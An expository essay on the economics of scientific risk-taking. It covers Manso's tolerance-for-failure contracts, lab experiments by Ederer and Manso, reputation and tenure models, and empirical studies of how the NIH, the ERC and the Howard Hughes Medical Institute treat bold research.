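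That payment would also attract people who want to do nothing, since shirkers fail even more often than explorers. The large reward for two successes deters them, because an explorer is 1.7 times as likely to earn it as someone who shirks in the first period. An explorer expects 7.09 in pay and bears costs of 2.26, which leaves 4.83, the same as using the known method throughout or shirking in the first period. If the principal cut either payment, one of these other two plans would become more attractive than exploring.

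The remaining payment is a bonus of 4 for succeeding in the second period after failing in the first. After failing, the agent goes back to the known method, and the bonus is the ordinary reward that keeps the agent working on it.

The principal does not always have to pay for failure itself. If the new method cost the agent less than about 0.94 instead of 1.2, the principal would only have to prevent shirking and would not need to pay the 2.83 for failure. The agent would still earn 4 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for a success followed by a failure. Manso also notes that if the new method could produce a spectacular first success, the best contract might reward that too.

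Gross and Bergstrom ruled out paying more for failure than for a dull paper, because scientists could then hide their dull papers. The agent in Manso's model has no reason to hide a success, because doing so would earn 2.83 at once but give up the chance of earning 17.67.

### What the principal pays for exploration

The schedule works only if the principal can promise it in advance. If the two sides agreed new terms each period, a reward for first-period success would lead the agent to use the known method, and a reward for first-period failure would encourage shirking. With the numbers above, short contracts could induce exploration only if the new method cost the agent less than about 0.28 of what the known one costs. An employer or funder who judges each year's results separately therefore gets routine work, even if both sides would prefer more exploratory work.

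The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking, but it also makes the known method more attractive, because the known method fails less often. The second effect is stronger when the new method demands a lot of effort from the agent. The principal then does best by promising to keep an agent who has failed, even if the principal would rather dismiss the agent once the failure has happened. Manso's examples of such a promise are academic tenure and the fixed period before the tenure decision during which a university cannot dismiss a researcher.

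Manso starts with an employer who has already decided to have exploration and finds the cheapest way to get it, whereas Gross and Bergstrom ask how much risk a community would choose for itself. Manso's agent does not mind risk, so the problem in his model is the money an employer has to pay when it cannot impose fines, rather than the risk to the agent's livelihood.

Even so, hidden choices still discourage bold work in his model. If the employer could see what the worker did, exploring would cost 2.26 and the known method 2, a difference of 0.26. When the employer can't see it, expected pay is 7.09 for exploring and 4 for the known method, a difference of 3.09. Tolerating failure makes exploration possible, but an employer will want exploration much less often than if the work were visible.

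In this numerical case, exploring would not be worthwhile over the two periods, because an explorer averages 0.86 successes and a user of the known method averages 1. As Manso points out, exploration becomes more worthwhile if a discovery can be used for more periods or by a whole team. Both are true of science, so the public has a reason to pay for exploration that a single employer lacks.

### Gold and lemonade

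Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory with a computer game closely based on the model. Thirty people at a Los Angeles laboratory each played several two-round games of prospecting for gold. In each round they could stay at home at no cost, dig in a known mountain that held gold half the time, or pay a little more to dig in an unexplored one that either always held gold or never did.

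The players faced three pay schemes: a fixed wage, a tenth of the gold from both rounds, and a tenth of the gold from the second round only. The last is a simple version of Manso's contract, because failing in the first round doesn't reduce a player's pay. When the unexplored mountain had a 35 per cent chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 players tried it first under the second-round scheme, compared with 9 when paid for both rounds and 3 on the fixed wage. Most of those on the fixed wage stayed at home.

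When the unexplored mountain had only a 5 per cent chance of being rich, the second-round scheme did badly. Seventeen of the 30 players stayed at home in the first round, whereas nobody did when paid for both rounds. The scheme penalises neither early failure nor early idleness, and people work in the unpaid round because they hope to learn something useful. When there is little to learn, the conflict between effort and risk returns.

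The larger experiment in Ederer and Manso (2013), *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, was more like real work than the model is. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district and said the manager had never tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell a quite different lemonade near the school, but anyone who moved there without also changing the recipe or the price would do worse at first.

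Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to one of three pay schemes, which paid 50 francs (the laboratory's currency) per round, half of all profits, or half of the profits from the last ten rounds only.

| | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Share of profits in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Choices away from the business district, first ten rounds | 60% | 51% | 82% |
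| Ended at the school | about 60% | about 40% | over 80% |
| Average profit per round, in francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |

People who earned nothing for the first ten rounds still made an effort during them. They spent roughly 30 seconds on each decision, about as long as those who earned a share of every round, compared with roughly 24 seconds for people on a fixed wage. The profits of those who went unpaid at first were about the same as everyone else's in the first half but higher in the second, when they returned to the best strategy they had found and refined it.

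As theory would suggest, risk aversion mattered most among people who earned a share of all profits. In that group, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to end at the school. Under the other two schemes, risk aversion made no clear difference.

Two further groups had the last-ten-rounds scheme, but the experiment would end early for anyone whose profits in the first ten rounds came to less than 800 francs. In the group with no consolation payment, only 45 per cent found the best location. In the other group, anyone cut off early would get 250 francs, and 65 per cent found it. These shares leave out people who were cut off. When Ederer and Manso compared everybody after ten rounds, the threat of being cut off still did harm, but the benefit of the consolation payment was no longer statistically clear. The result also depends on the threshold, which they had set low enough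 for people to reach by following the old manager's advice.

The experiment supports the part of Manso's argument about the timing of rewards, but it is weaker evidence about science. The participants knew the result of each attempt within seconds, there was a better location to find, and nobody could lose more than an hour and a few dollars. A scientist may need years to learn that an idea is wrong, and by then the period in which failure isn't penalized may be over.

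### Effort and risk inside one long project

Some projects last so long that a scientist works on only a few in a career, so the useful record is the progress of a single project. *Optimal Project Management* models this case. Progress moves up and down at random, but the agent can push it upwards with effort. The principal sees the progress but not the effort, and the project pays off only when progress reaches a target.

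Because pay for progress exposes the agent to luck, the principal should act as if effort were visible but cost more than it does, by the factor

κ = 1 + φηrσ²

Here φ measures how burdensome effort is, η how much the agent dislikes risk, r the interest rate, and σ² how noisy progress is. With the values in the model's main illustration, κ is 5. The principal therefore asks for less effort, gives up sooner after setbacks and, if there is a choice of targets, sets a more modest one. In the model, a principal may also prefer a steadier project where a social planner would choose a more volatile one. This caution arises even without any hidden choice of risk.

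In the version of the model with a faster but riskier route, rewarding progress tempts the agent to take that route, because faster progress means more pay. To prevent this near the end of the project, the principal has to penalise breakdowns by at least g/λ times the reward for progress, where g is the extra speed and λ the extra rate of breakdowns. The reward and the penalty both have to be larger when the principal wants more effort. Motivating effort therefore becomes more expensive once the principal insists on the safe route, so the best contract abruptly reduces the required effort at that point, even though the project is closer to success.

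In a long project, rewards for hard work can encourage risk early on, while the fear of losing work already done can discourage it later. For example, a doctoral student might reasonably try a risky idea in the first year but not in the last.

Unlike Manso's contract, this basic one can be replaced by a series of short agreements without loss, because everyone can see the project's progress and nobody learns anything privately about whether the method is good. The agent smooths out good and bad years by saving and borrowing freely. In practice, outsiders can seldom see the progress of unfinished research, and a young scientist cannot easily borrow against a future discovery. The model therefore fits a company laboratory, or a supervisor who follows the work closely, better than it fits a scattered scientific field.

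### Reputation begins with the first result

Early results can affect later pay even when no contract links the two. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first circulated in 1982) studies workers whose ability is unknown at the start, even to themselves. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, and they revise their view after every result. Workers therefore have a reason to work hard even at a flat wage, because good results make them look able.

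The incentive is strongest at the beginning of a career. Suppose a career contains ten projects, effort e costs e²/2, and each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so that the efficient effort is 1. Suppose also that ability varies as much between people as luck does between projects. Given the weight that employers would then put on each result, effort is 1.93 on the first project, 0.65 on the fifth and zero on the last. Young workers work too hard because their first results count in every later judgement, while older ones work too little because employers already have a good idea of their ability. Employers expect this effort at each stage and allow for it, but a young worker who eased off would look less able.

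Reputation also changes which projects people want. Suppose that half the scientists in a field are able and half are not, and that everyone can see which project each scientist chooses. A routine project succeeds equally often for both kinds, so it reveals nothing about ability. A bold one succeeds with probability 0.4 for the able and 0.1 for the others. After a success, colleagues raise their estimate that the scientist is able from 0.5 to 0.8, and after a failure they lower it to 0.4. The estimate stays at 0.5 on average, but if pay follows the estimate and utility is the square root of pay, the bold project gives an average utility of 0.698 and the routine one 0.707.

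That reason for caution does not depend on hidden effort or hidden risk. Holmström made a similar point about managers, who may avoid an investment because its result would reveal their talent. The effect in this example is small, and a hiring bar can reverse it. If a department hires only people whose estimate is above 0.6, only the bold project gives a scientist a chance of being hired.

Extremely hard problems also protect a scientist's reputation, because failing at something that defeats everyone is weak evidence of low ability. A scientist who worries about looking mediocre may therefore choose routine or hopeless projects and avoid moderately hard ones, where success or failure would reveal more about ability.

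### Tenure as insurance

Tenure gives established academics the right to keep their posts until retirement unless there is serious cause to dismiss them. It looks like the obvious solution because a failed project no longer threatens their livelihood.

But in Gross and Bergstrom's model, a flat wage removes the conflict only if the community can see who is working, and tenure provides security without making effort visible. Tenure should therefore act more like secure funding, which lowered effort much more than it raised risk in the numerical example. Some tenured scientists keep working because they enjoy research or want the esteem of colleagues, and a tenure committee that could identify them would get bold research at almost no cost. But six years of hard work are only moderate evidence of such motivation, because someone who dislikes research may work hard until tenure to win a job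 for life.

Tenure also comes too late in a career to match Manso's best contract, which forgives early failures and rewards late successes. Young scientists on the tenure track must succeed by a fixed date or leave, and their failures are forgiven only after they have succeeded. A committee that counts papers will also treat a failure followed by a success the same as a success followed by a failure, although Manso's contract pays 6.83 for the first and nothing for the second. Funders that support a person for longer, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, tolerate some failure earlier in the career.

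A better reason for tenure may be its effect on hiring rather than on the holder's own research. In *Incentives in Academics* (1988), Carmichael started from the fact that professors choose their own future colleagues, because only people in a field can judge who is good at it. If a university with a fixed budget could replace its weaker professors with stronger ones, professors who helped to hire a brilliant newcomer would put their own jobs at risk. They would do better to recommend someone slightly worse than themselves, and the university could not tell. With tenure, they can recommend the best candidate without risking their jobs.

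This is a problem of hidden information about candidates, not hidden effort. It explains why universities have tenure and football clubs do not, since footballers do not choose their teammates. So a finding that professors work less after tenure, or become no bolder, would not be enough to show that tenure is a mistake, because one would also have to know whom departments would have hired without it.

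### What happens after tenure

*Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi and colleagues, PNAS, 2025), the largest study of the question, combined seven sources of data on more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. On average, scientists published more each year as the tenure decision approached, and output peaked just before they got tenure. Theories of hidden effort and of career concerns would both predict this pattern.

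After tenure, researchers in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry kept publishing at about the same high rate, while output in fields such as mathematics and sociology fell substantially. One likely reason is that tenure protects a biologist's salary but doesn't fund the laboratory. The head of a laboratory has to keep winning grants to pay for students, staff and equipment, and each application brings another review of their record. Mathematicians need much less money to continue their research, so tenure removes more of the pressure on them.

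Tripodi and colleagues also found that scientists turned to more novel work after tenure but produced fewer highly cited papers. The shift to novel work supports the view of tenure as insurance. The drop in highly cited papers is harder to reconcile with that view, because scientists who take more risks should have more major successes among the papers they publish.

Several explanations could reconcile the two. If effort makes papers better as well as more frequent, scientists who take more risk and work less could easily write more unusual papers and fewer outstanding ones. Unusual papers may also take longer to collect citations. Or, before tenure, scientists may have chosen topics that their colleagues would cite, and after it, topics that interested them. Citation counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

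The timing is fairly good evidence that tenure itself plays some part. Tripodi and colleagues compared people of the same career age who got tenure in different years, and also compared academics with researchers in settings that have no tenure. The change followed the year of tenure rather than career age. But universities give tenure to people who have recently done well, partly through luck, so we would expect them to publish fewer highly cited papers afterwards even if they worked just as hard. Luck of that kind would not make their later work more novel, so the shift in novelty is the firmer of the two findings.

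## Do scientists play safe, and is hidden action the reason?

Gross and Bergstrom's theory of why scientists avoid risk requires that scientists take less risk than would be best for science, and that hidden effort is part of the reason. There is good evidence that funders penalise bold work, but much less evidence that bolder work would produce more on average, and hardly any that separates hidden effort from other causes of caution.

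### What biomedical scientists choose to study

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, which tags each paper with the chemicals it concerns. They treated two chemicals in the same paper as a link and checked whether earlier papers had made it. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated old ones, 12.4 per cent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the literature.

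These shares hardly changed over 25 years, although untried links went from 22 times as numerous as known ones to 188 times. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are not taking full advantage of new opportunities. But the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and most of those links are probably not worth studying.

Published papers also undercount bold attempts, because a failed attempt leaves no paper. Suppose projects with a new link or a new chemical succeed half as often as projects that repeat old links. Bold projects would then make up about 25 per cent of attempts, although only 14.2 per cent of published links are new. If they succeed a third as often, they would make up about 33 per cent of attempts.

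Foster and colleagues also compared citations. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. At these averages, a new-link project would match a repeat project's expected citations if it succeeded 76 per cent as often, and a new-chemical project would do so if it succeeded 65 per cent as often. Foster and colleagues think bold projects succeed less often than this, and that scientists who attempt them are gambling on exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry did introduce new chemicals and links more often than other authors.

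If citations measure scientific value, this result counts against the claim that scientists are too cautious. Repeat projects would earn the most citations per attempt on average, and scientists would already be taking more risk than maximises output. In the earlier two-project example, the risky project was better for science because its successes were worth four times as much as safe ones, whereas here the ratio is about 1.5. Anyone who thinks biomedical chemistry is too cautious has to argue that citations understate the value of bold work. That is plausible, because a paper that opens a new line of research may get little credit for what others later do with it, but we cannot test it with Foster and colleagues' data.

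### What funders do with bold records

The European Union created the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined about 10,000 applications from its first seven years. They called a paper highly novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if those journals were different enough in subject to put the paper in the top 1 per cent of its field and year. Such papers are more likely than others to be among the most cited, and also among the least cited.

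Applicants who had published at least one highly novel paper in the previous five years were less likely to win a grant. This held even among applicants with a paper in the most-cited 1 per cent of their field, and the penalty was larger for people early in their careers. The council's call for risky work did not attract unusually bold applicants. About 1 per cent of their papers were in the most novel 1 per cent, the same share as for scientists worldwide.

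The grants averaged 2 million euros and lasted five years. Veugelers and colleagues compared how winners' and losers' work changed after they applied, to see whether the grants made scientists bolder. Established winners' work did not become more novel relative to that of established losers. Early-career winners' work did, but only relative to that of applicants who lost at the second, final stage. Part of that gap arose because those losers cut back on novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that taking risks is not rewarded.

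The largest study of how funders treat risk concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined whether the NIH renewed R01 grants, the standard grants for independent biomedical laboratories. Their data covered 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, of which 45.2 per cent led to renewal. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it had supported.

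| Measure | What counts as bold | Renewal rate of the boldest tenth compared with the least bold tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs that are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs that no other grant in the same review group uses | 4.0 points lower |

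Azoulay and Greenblatt compared investigators of similar age, past citations, past funding and institution, whose grants the same panel had reviewed. The penalties shrank somewhat but remained when they also compared grants with similar numbers of papers in similar journals. They present these results as correlations, because bold investigators may differ in ways the data do not show. Their data covered only grants that the NIH had already funded once, so they could not tell how many bold proposals it had initially rejected.

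Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty for risk is too harsh, though some penalty could be sensible because some risky projects are bad ideas. First, on most of their measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and for novel research, where reviewers know least about what a success would be worth and should be most willing to explore. Second, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from bold grants more often than papers from cautious ones. We would expect this if panels held bold grants to a higher standard, because the ones that passed would do better on average.

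The argument from patents has a weakness that matters especially for risk. Better results among renewed bold grants may reflect a wider spread in quality, not a stricter standard. Suppose bold and cautious grants have the same average quality, but the quality of bold grants varies twice as much. If the panel renews every grant above that average, the renewed bold grants will on average be twice as far above the same bar as the renewed cautious ones.

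### How well do these measures capture risk?

All of these studies rely on published papers, so none of them measures the model's scientific risk, which is the chance that even full effort yields nothing publishable. Azoulay and Greenblatt left out grants that produced no papers. The evidence therefore excludes scientists with nothing to show, although the theory centres on how they are treated.

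In a newer summary of their work, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice made before the work begins, but they have to infer that choice from its results, so a bold project that ends in a routine paper looks cautious. In the earlier example with three possible results, every scientist took the same risk, yet about three in ten of those who published had a major paper and would have looked bolder than the rest.

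The extreme-tails measure comes closest to the model, in which more risk spreads results out. But the gap between a grant's best and worst papers also widens as the grant produces more papers. If citation ranks were random, the average gap would be 33 percentile points for two papers and 78 for eight. Productive laboratories therefore look riskier than they are. Since the NIH tends to renew productive laboratories, this flaw probably makes the penalty for risk look smaller than it is.

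Novelty is a weaker proxy for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt point to Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. It was new and contradicted medical opinion, but it was easy to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacterium himself. By contrast, Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours recruit blood vessels was technically hard and so uncertain that few others joined him for over a decade. In the NIH data, grants whose papers used recently coined pairs of keywords were more likely to be renewed, while risky grants were less likely to be renewed, by about the same amount.

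The European study found the opposite for novelty, perhaps because it measured something else. A new pair of keywords can indicate a fashionable topic, while an unusual reference list suggests the author has drawn on distant fields. The European result is therefore better evidence that panels distrust unfamiliar combinations than that they distrust risk.

Moving into a new field reflects risk to the scientist more than risk in the project. A chemist who takes up immunology may fail at an experiment that an immunologist would find routine. Choosing a topic that stands out from other scientists' work is also an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because others may have avoided the topic for good reasons.

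### How much do scientists care about output?

The conflict in the theory is milder if scientists care about discovery for its own sake as well as about pay. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated these preferences from a survey of 4,003 professors at major American universities.

The survey asked professors to name the lowest salary they would accept if their university offered them an extra $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of funding, and $68 to avoid one hour of administrative work.

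Bertolotti and colleagues then fitted a model in which professors value salary, research output and free time. In the model, raising an average professor's salary from the 10th to the 90th percentile increased their utility by roughly 60 per cent, while the same move in research output increased it by only a few per cent. This supports the theory's assumption that scientists care a great deal about their livelihoods.

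In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, scientists would choose a noticeably bolder tradition if they valued an extra unit of average output a sixth as much as an extra unit of pay. The survey's figure of 10 cents on the dollar is a little lower, but the comparison is rough. Professors were valuing their own research, which may bring them prestige and promotion, and guaranteed funding also saves them time writing grant applications. For both reasons, 10 cents overstates how much they value knowledge for its own sake. But they may also care about their colleagues' discoveries, which the survey did not ask about.

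The answers are also hypothetical, and only 3.3 per cent of the professors who received the survey completed it, although their grants and publications were similar to those of the professors who did not.

The estimates provide little evidence about whether scientists need a reward to work at all. Bertolotti and colleagues assume in their model that an hour of research is as burdensome as an hour of fundraising. The outcome of the two-project example depended on how much scientists dislike working, and the survey doesn't show how strong that dislike is among real scientists.

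Professors also rated the riskiness of their own research from 0 to 10. The average was 4.63, and on average they guessed that colleagues would rate their work 4.57. Few seem to think of their research as especially safe, but the scale had no fixed standard, so the ratings cannot show whether the level of risk is right.

### Causes that need no hidden effort

Several explanations of caution, including hidden ability, would hold even if everyone could see how hard each scientist worked. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that professors at the 90th percentile believe they are about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th, after adjusting for field and other characteristics. If the true differences are nearly that large, scientists have a strong motive to avoid projects that would reveal their talent, a motive Holmström saw in managers.

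Another explanation is that scientists need approval before they start. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), assume that an experiment is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. They imagine a decisive test for life on Mars, in a field where 70 per cent of scientists are sure there is none and 30 per cent are sure there is. The test is worth 1 to each scientist it proves wrong and 0 to each scientist whose view it confirms.

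Suppose 30 per cent of scientists believe in Martian life and 70 per cent do not. A believer expects a test to prove her right and change the minds of the 70 per cent, so she values publishing the result at 0.7. A disbeliever values it at 0.3 for the same reason. Reviewers judge a grant proposal before the result is known. If they care only about what they themselves will learn, they value the test at 0, because each expects to be right. If they care about what their colleagues will learn, their average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

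The gap is larger for unpopular ideas. If only 5 per cent of the field believes in Martian life, a believer expects to change 95 per cent of minds and values publication at 0.95. The same calculation for the reviewers gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.1. Journals judge finished work, so unlike grant panels, they reward scientists for acting on a correct belief that few others share. The experiment in this example always works, so the mechanism discourages unpopular ideas rather than projects that are likely to fail.

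### Cautious laboratories may simply have more descendants

Scientists could also become more cautious as a group without anyone choosing caution. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a field of 100 laboratories, each permanently cautious or bold. Cautious laboratories succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn 1 unit of credit for each success. Bold ones succeed much less often, at rates that vary between laboratories, but earn more for each success. In each round an old laboratory closes, and a student from a highly credited laboratory opens a new one of the same kind as the one they trained in.

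This process often favours bold laboratories, because the most successful laboratories tend to be bold, and these laboratories train the next generation. In one set of simulations where a bold success earned 10 units, bold laboratories averaged about 0.5 units per round and cautious ones 0.8, yet each kind took over the field equally often. Fiercer competition for places favoured bold laboratories further, contrary to a common view that competition makes science conservative.

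Bold laboratories lose some of their advantage if success is hard to pass on. An economist who models household bargaining can teach students to build more such models, but Einstein could not teach his students to repeat his success. When O'Connor gave each new bold laboratory a chance of success unrelated to its parent's, cautious laboratories did much better and could take over the field. She offers the model to show how caution could arise, not as evidence that it arose this way. The model leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly, which might favour safe projects.

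### The price of changing direction

Moving to a new field also puts scientists at a disadvantage, because much of what they know is less useful there. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that investigators who pivoted published fewer papers in the next funding period. They cite earlier work by Ryan Hill and colleagues, who call this disadvantage a "pivot penalty".

Some caution about changing fields may therefore be good for the public too. If moving takes extra work, that would also worsen the conflict in Gross and Bergstrom's model, which doesn't account for such work.

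### Cautious funders

Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers argued in their review of risky research that caution can come from applicants, reviewers, panels or the funding agency. Several experiments suggest that reviewers contribute. In one at Harvard Medical School, described by Veugelers and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel ones. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers invented comments on proposals and varied the risks they mentioned. The risks predicted reviewers' scores better than the strengths did. Reviewers' own tolerance for risk made no difference, which suggests that their caution comes from how they judge proposals rather than from their temperament.

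Review panels that seek agreement can make funding more cautious, because bold proposals tend to divide reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments* (2023), found that scientists would rather fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and that experts on the topic had the strongest preference for them. Applying those preferences to earlier studies of NIH-style review would change the decision on one project in ten. This seems at odds with Gross and Bergstrom's account, in which scientists themselves prefer caution. But funding decisions put other people's livelihoods at risk, and the same scientists might be more cautious with their own.

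Funding officials can be cautious even without a review panel. The US National Science Foundation once let programme officers fund high-risk ideas without outside review, and Veugelers and colleagues report that the officers spent only a small part of the available money. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials want to show politicians steady successes. This may be a hidden-action problem between officials and politicians, because politicians can see failed projects but not how carefully officials chose them.

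Programmes for risky research are also small. In 2021 the NIH made 106 awards through its high-risk schemes, worth 1.8 per cent of its spending on R01 and equivalent grants. Stephan and Franzoni, writing for Brookings (2023), doubt that the NIH's more numerous exploratory grants, the R21s, do much to help. Researchers use these short grants to prepare R01 applications, so they have a strong incentive to publish quickly.

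Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists with Fast Grants, a funding scheme from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. But scientists may notice a rejected proposal more easily than the effect of customs they have always lived with, so they may blame funders too much.

### Which tests could separate the causes?

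These explanations can all be true at once, but they differ on where caution should be weakest.

| Cause | Where caution should be weaker | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort | Where outsiders can see who worked | No direct test |
| Hidden ability | Among scientists whose talent is well established | The NIH penalty was smaller for National Academy members, but the estimate is imprecise |
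| Review before the work | Where scientists need no approval to start | No direct test |
| Selection among laboratories | Where students can repeat a bold laboratory's success | Simulations only |
| Cost of changing field | Among bold projects within a scientist's own field | Fewer papers after a pivot |
| Funders' caution | Under funders with different rules | Experiments with reviewers |

The most studied test of hidden effort is whether scientists take more risks when their income is more secure, but it is a weak one. Scientists turned to more novel work after tenure, and Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, who have long and forgiving grants, produced more hits and more flops than similar NIH grantees. The European grants had little effect on novelty. Hidden effort is compatible with either a small rise in boldness or one too small to detect, because secure income does not make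 effort visible, and partly guaranteed funding raised risk only slightly in Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example. Several other explanations also predict that security makes scientists bolder.

As the worked examples showed, failure is much weaker evidence of idleness on a risky project than on a safe one. Reviewers who want to reward hard work should therefore be more lenient when a project they know was risky fails. In the NIH data, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that reviewers did the opposite, even among grants with similar publications.

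They also split the grants by how far the original proposal departed from the investigator's earlier work. Investigators who carried out an approved change of direction were penalised about as much as those who changed direction without announcing it. Reviewers had known about the risk in advance, so the penalty is hard to explain as a sensible response to hidden effort. They may instead have doubted the prospects of the next project, or disliked the work. Hidden effort could still affect how a field awards jobs and prestige, which the study did not examine.

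The most useful test would compare fields in which hidden effort and advance review predict opposite results. In high-energy physics, the whole field can see that a large team worked, but the team needs approval and money years in advance. Hidden effort should therefore cause little caution there, while advance review should cause a lot. A mathematician's effort is nearly invisible, but proving a theorem needs no laboratory and often no grant, so the predictions are reversed. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. It would have to include failed attempts and use a measure of risk that works in both fields.

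The NIH could settle some of the narrower questions because it holds the applications it rejected, which outside researchers seldom get to see. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay proposed that the agency use them to check whether bold proposals are already at a disadvantage in their first round, and that it run randomised trials of changes to peer review. But even NIH staff can see only the average score for each application, because the agency destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality. Those scores would be the best record of how much reviewers disagreed.

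## Which changes to rewards and funding could loosen the conflict?

A reform can loosen the conflict between rewarding effort and encouraging risk by making effort or risk easier to see, by paying scientists more when they fail, or by changing how steeply rewards rise with the value of a result. Funders and journals have tried most of these approaches. The best-studied reform is long-term support for a person instead of a project.

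### Funding people for a long time

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, appoints scientists for several years at a time and lets them choose what to work on. According to a critical review on the blog Nintil, it renews more than 80 per cent of appointments, half of its investigators keep their support for about 16 years or longer, and those it drops get two more years of funding. The institute's first review of a scientist is lenient about results, and its second is stricter. Scientists therefore have more insurance against early failure and are judged on a longer record.

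Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Because the prize winners had somewhat weaker records, the economists asked the institute's administrators what the selection panel looked for, and estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from details such as career age, NIH funding and highly cited papers written since leaving a mentor's laboratory. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees, then compared how the two groups' work changed over time. MIT News describes a second comparison group of 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects.

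Relative to the prize winners, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers after their appointment and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more flops, defined as papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They took up new keywords more often, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

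If papers of all kinds rose by 39 per cent and flops by 35 per cent, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The extra flops are therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, although scientists who take more risk would be expected to produce more hits and more flops. The count also leaves out projects that produced no paper.

The main criticism is that the institute may simply have picked better scientists. Before their appointment, the investigators already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the average prize winner, and by the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. The statistical model of who won an appointment explained only 16 per cent of the variation, and the panel interviewed candidates, so it probably knew things that citation counts do not show.

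The blogger at Nintil compares this to choosing last year's best fund managers, some of whom were skilled and some lucky, with the same past returns. If the panel can tell skilled scientists from lucky ones, those it picks will keep doing well and the lucky ones will fall back, even if the institute's money changes nothing. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline. With a simpler statistical method, which is less vulnerable to differences in trend between the groups, the estimated gain in top papers was 43 per cent instead of 96.

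Azoulay and colleagues accepted that they could not rule out a subtle form of selection. They noted that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply, and that the two groups' topics had been about equally novel beforehand. Talent alone also does not explain why appointees would change direction. But one measure of direction, the age of the keywords in appointees' papers, changed by only 0.027 years, or about ten days.

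Even if the whole effect is real, it may not carry over to ordinary scientists. The institute supports roughly 250 people whose records show that they work hard without supervision, and for whom hidden effort therefore matters least. A funder who offered everyone the same terms would have to worry more about people who would then work less. Azoulay himself has doubted that the model can scale.

The NIH has a similar scheme, the Pioneer Award, which gives a scientist about 700,000 dollars a year for five years. In an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, 94 experts who did not rely on citations rated the winners' papers well above those of matched NIH grantees. For the same money, however, a random set of ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. The award may also change less than it seems to, since 80 per cent of the applicants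 who did not win pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway.

### Longer grants for everyone

The Howard Hughes institute has since lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, on the grounds that stable support lets scientists take more risk. The programme also provides money, freedom and prestige, so its results cannot isolate the effect of time. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of time and money with a survey of 4,175 professors at major American universities. They offered each professor an imaginary grant with a randomly chosen value of 100,000 to 2 million dollars and a randomly chosen length of two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included pursuing riskier projects, working faster and enlarging existing projects.

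Just over half of the survey's respondents chose riskier projects. On average, the length of the grant made no clear difference to that choice, but it did matter for tenured professors. By the survey's estimates, lengthening a grant from five years to seven would raise the share of tenured professors who choose riskier projects by about 3 percentage points more than the share of untenured ones. A longer grant does not move the fixed date of an untenured professor's tenure decision, so long funding seems to supplement job security but cannot replace it.

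Professors with longer grants were less likely to say they would work faster. This may mean they would do more careful research, or that they would slacken slightly, as the theory predicts when funding is secure. The survey doesn't show which. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand what they were already doing. All these effects were small, since changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent moved the answers by only one or two points.

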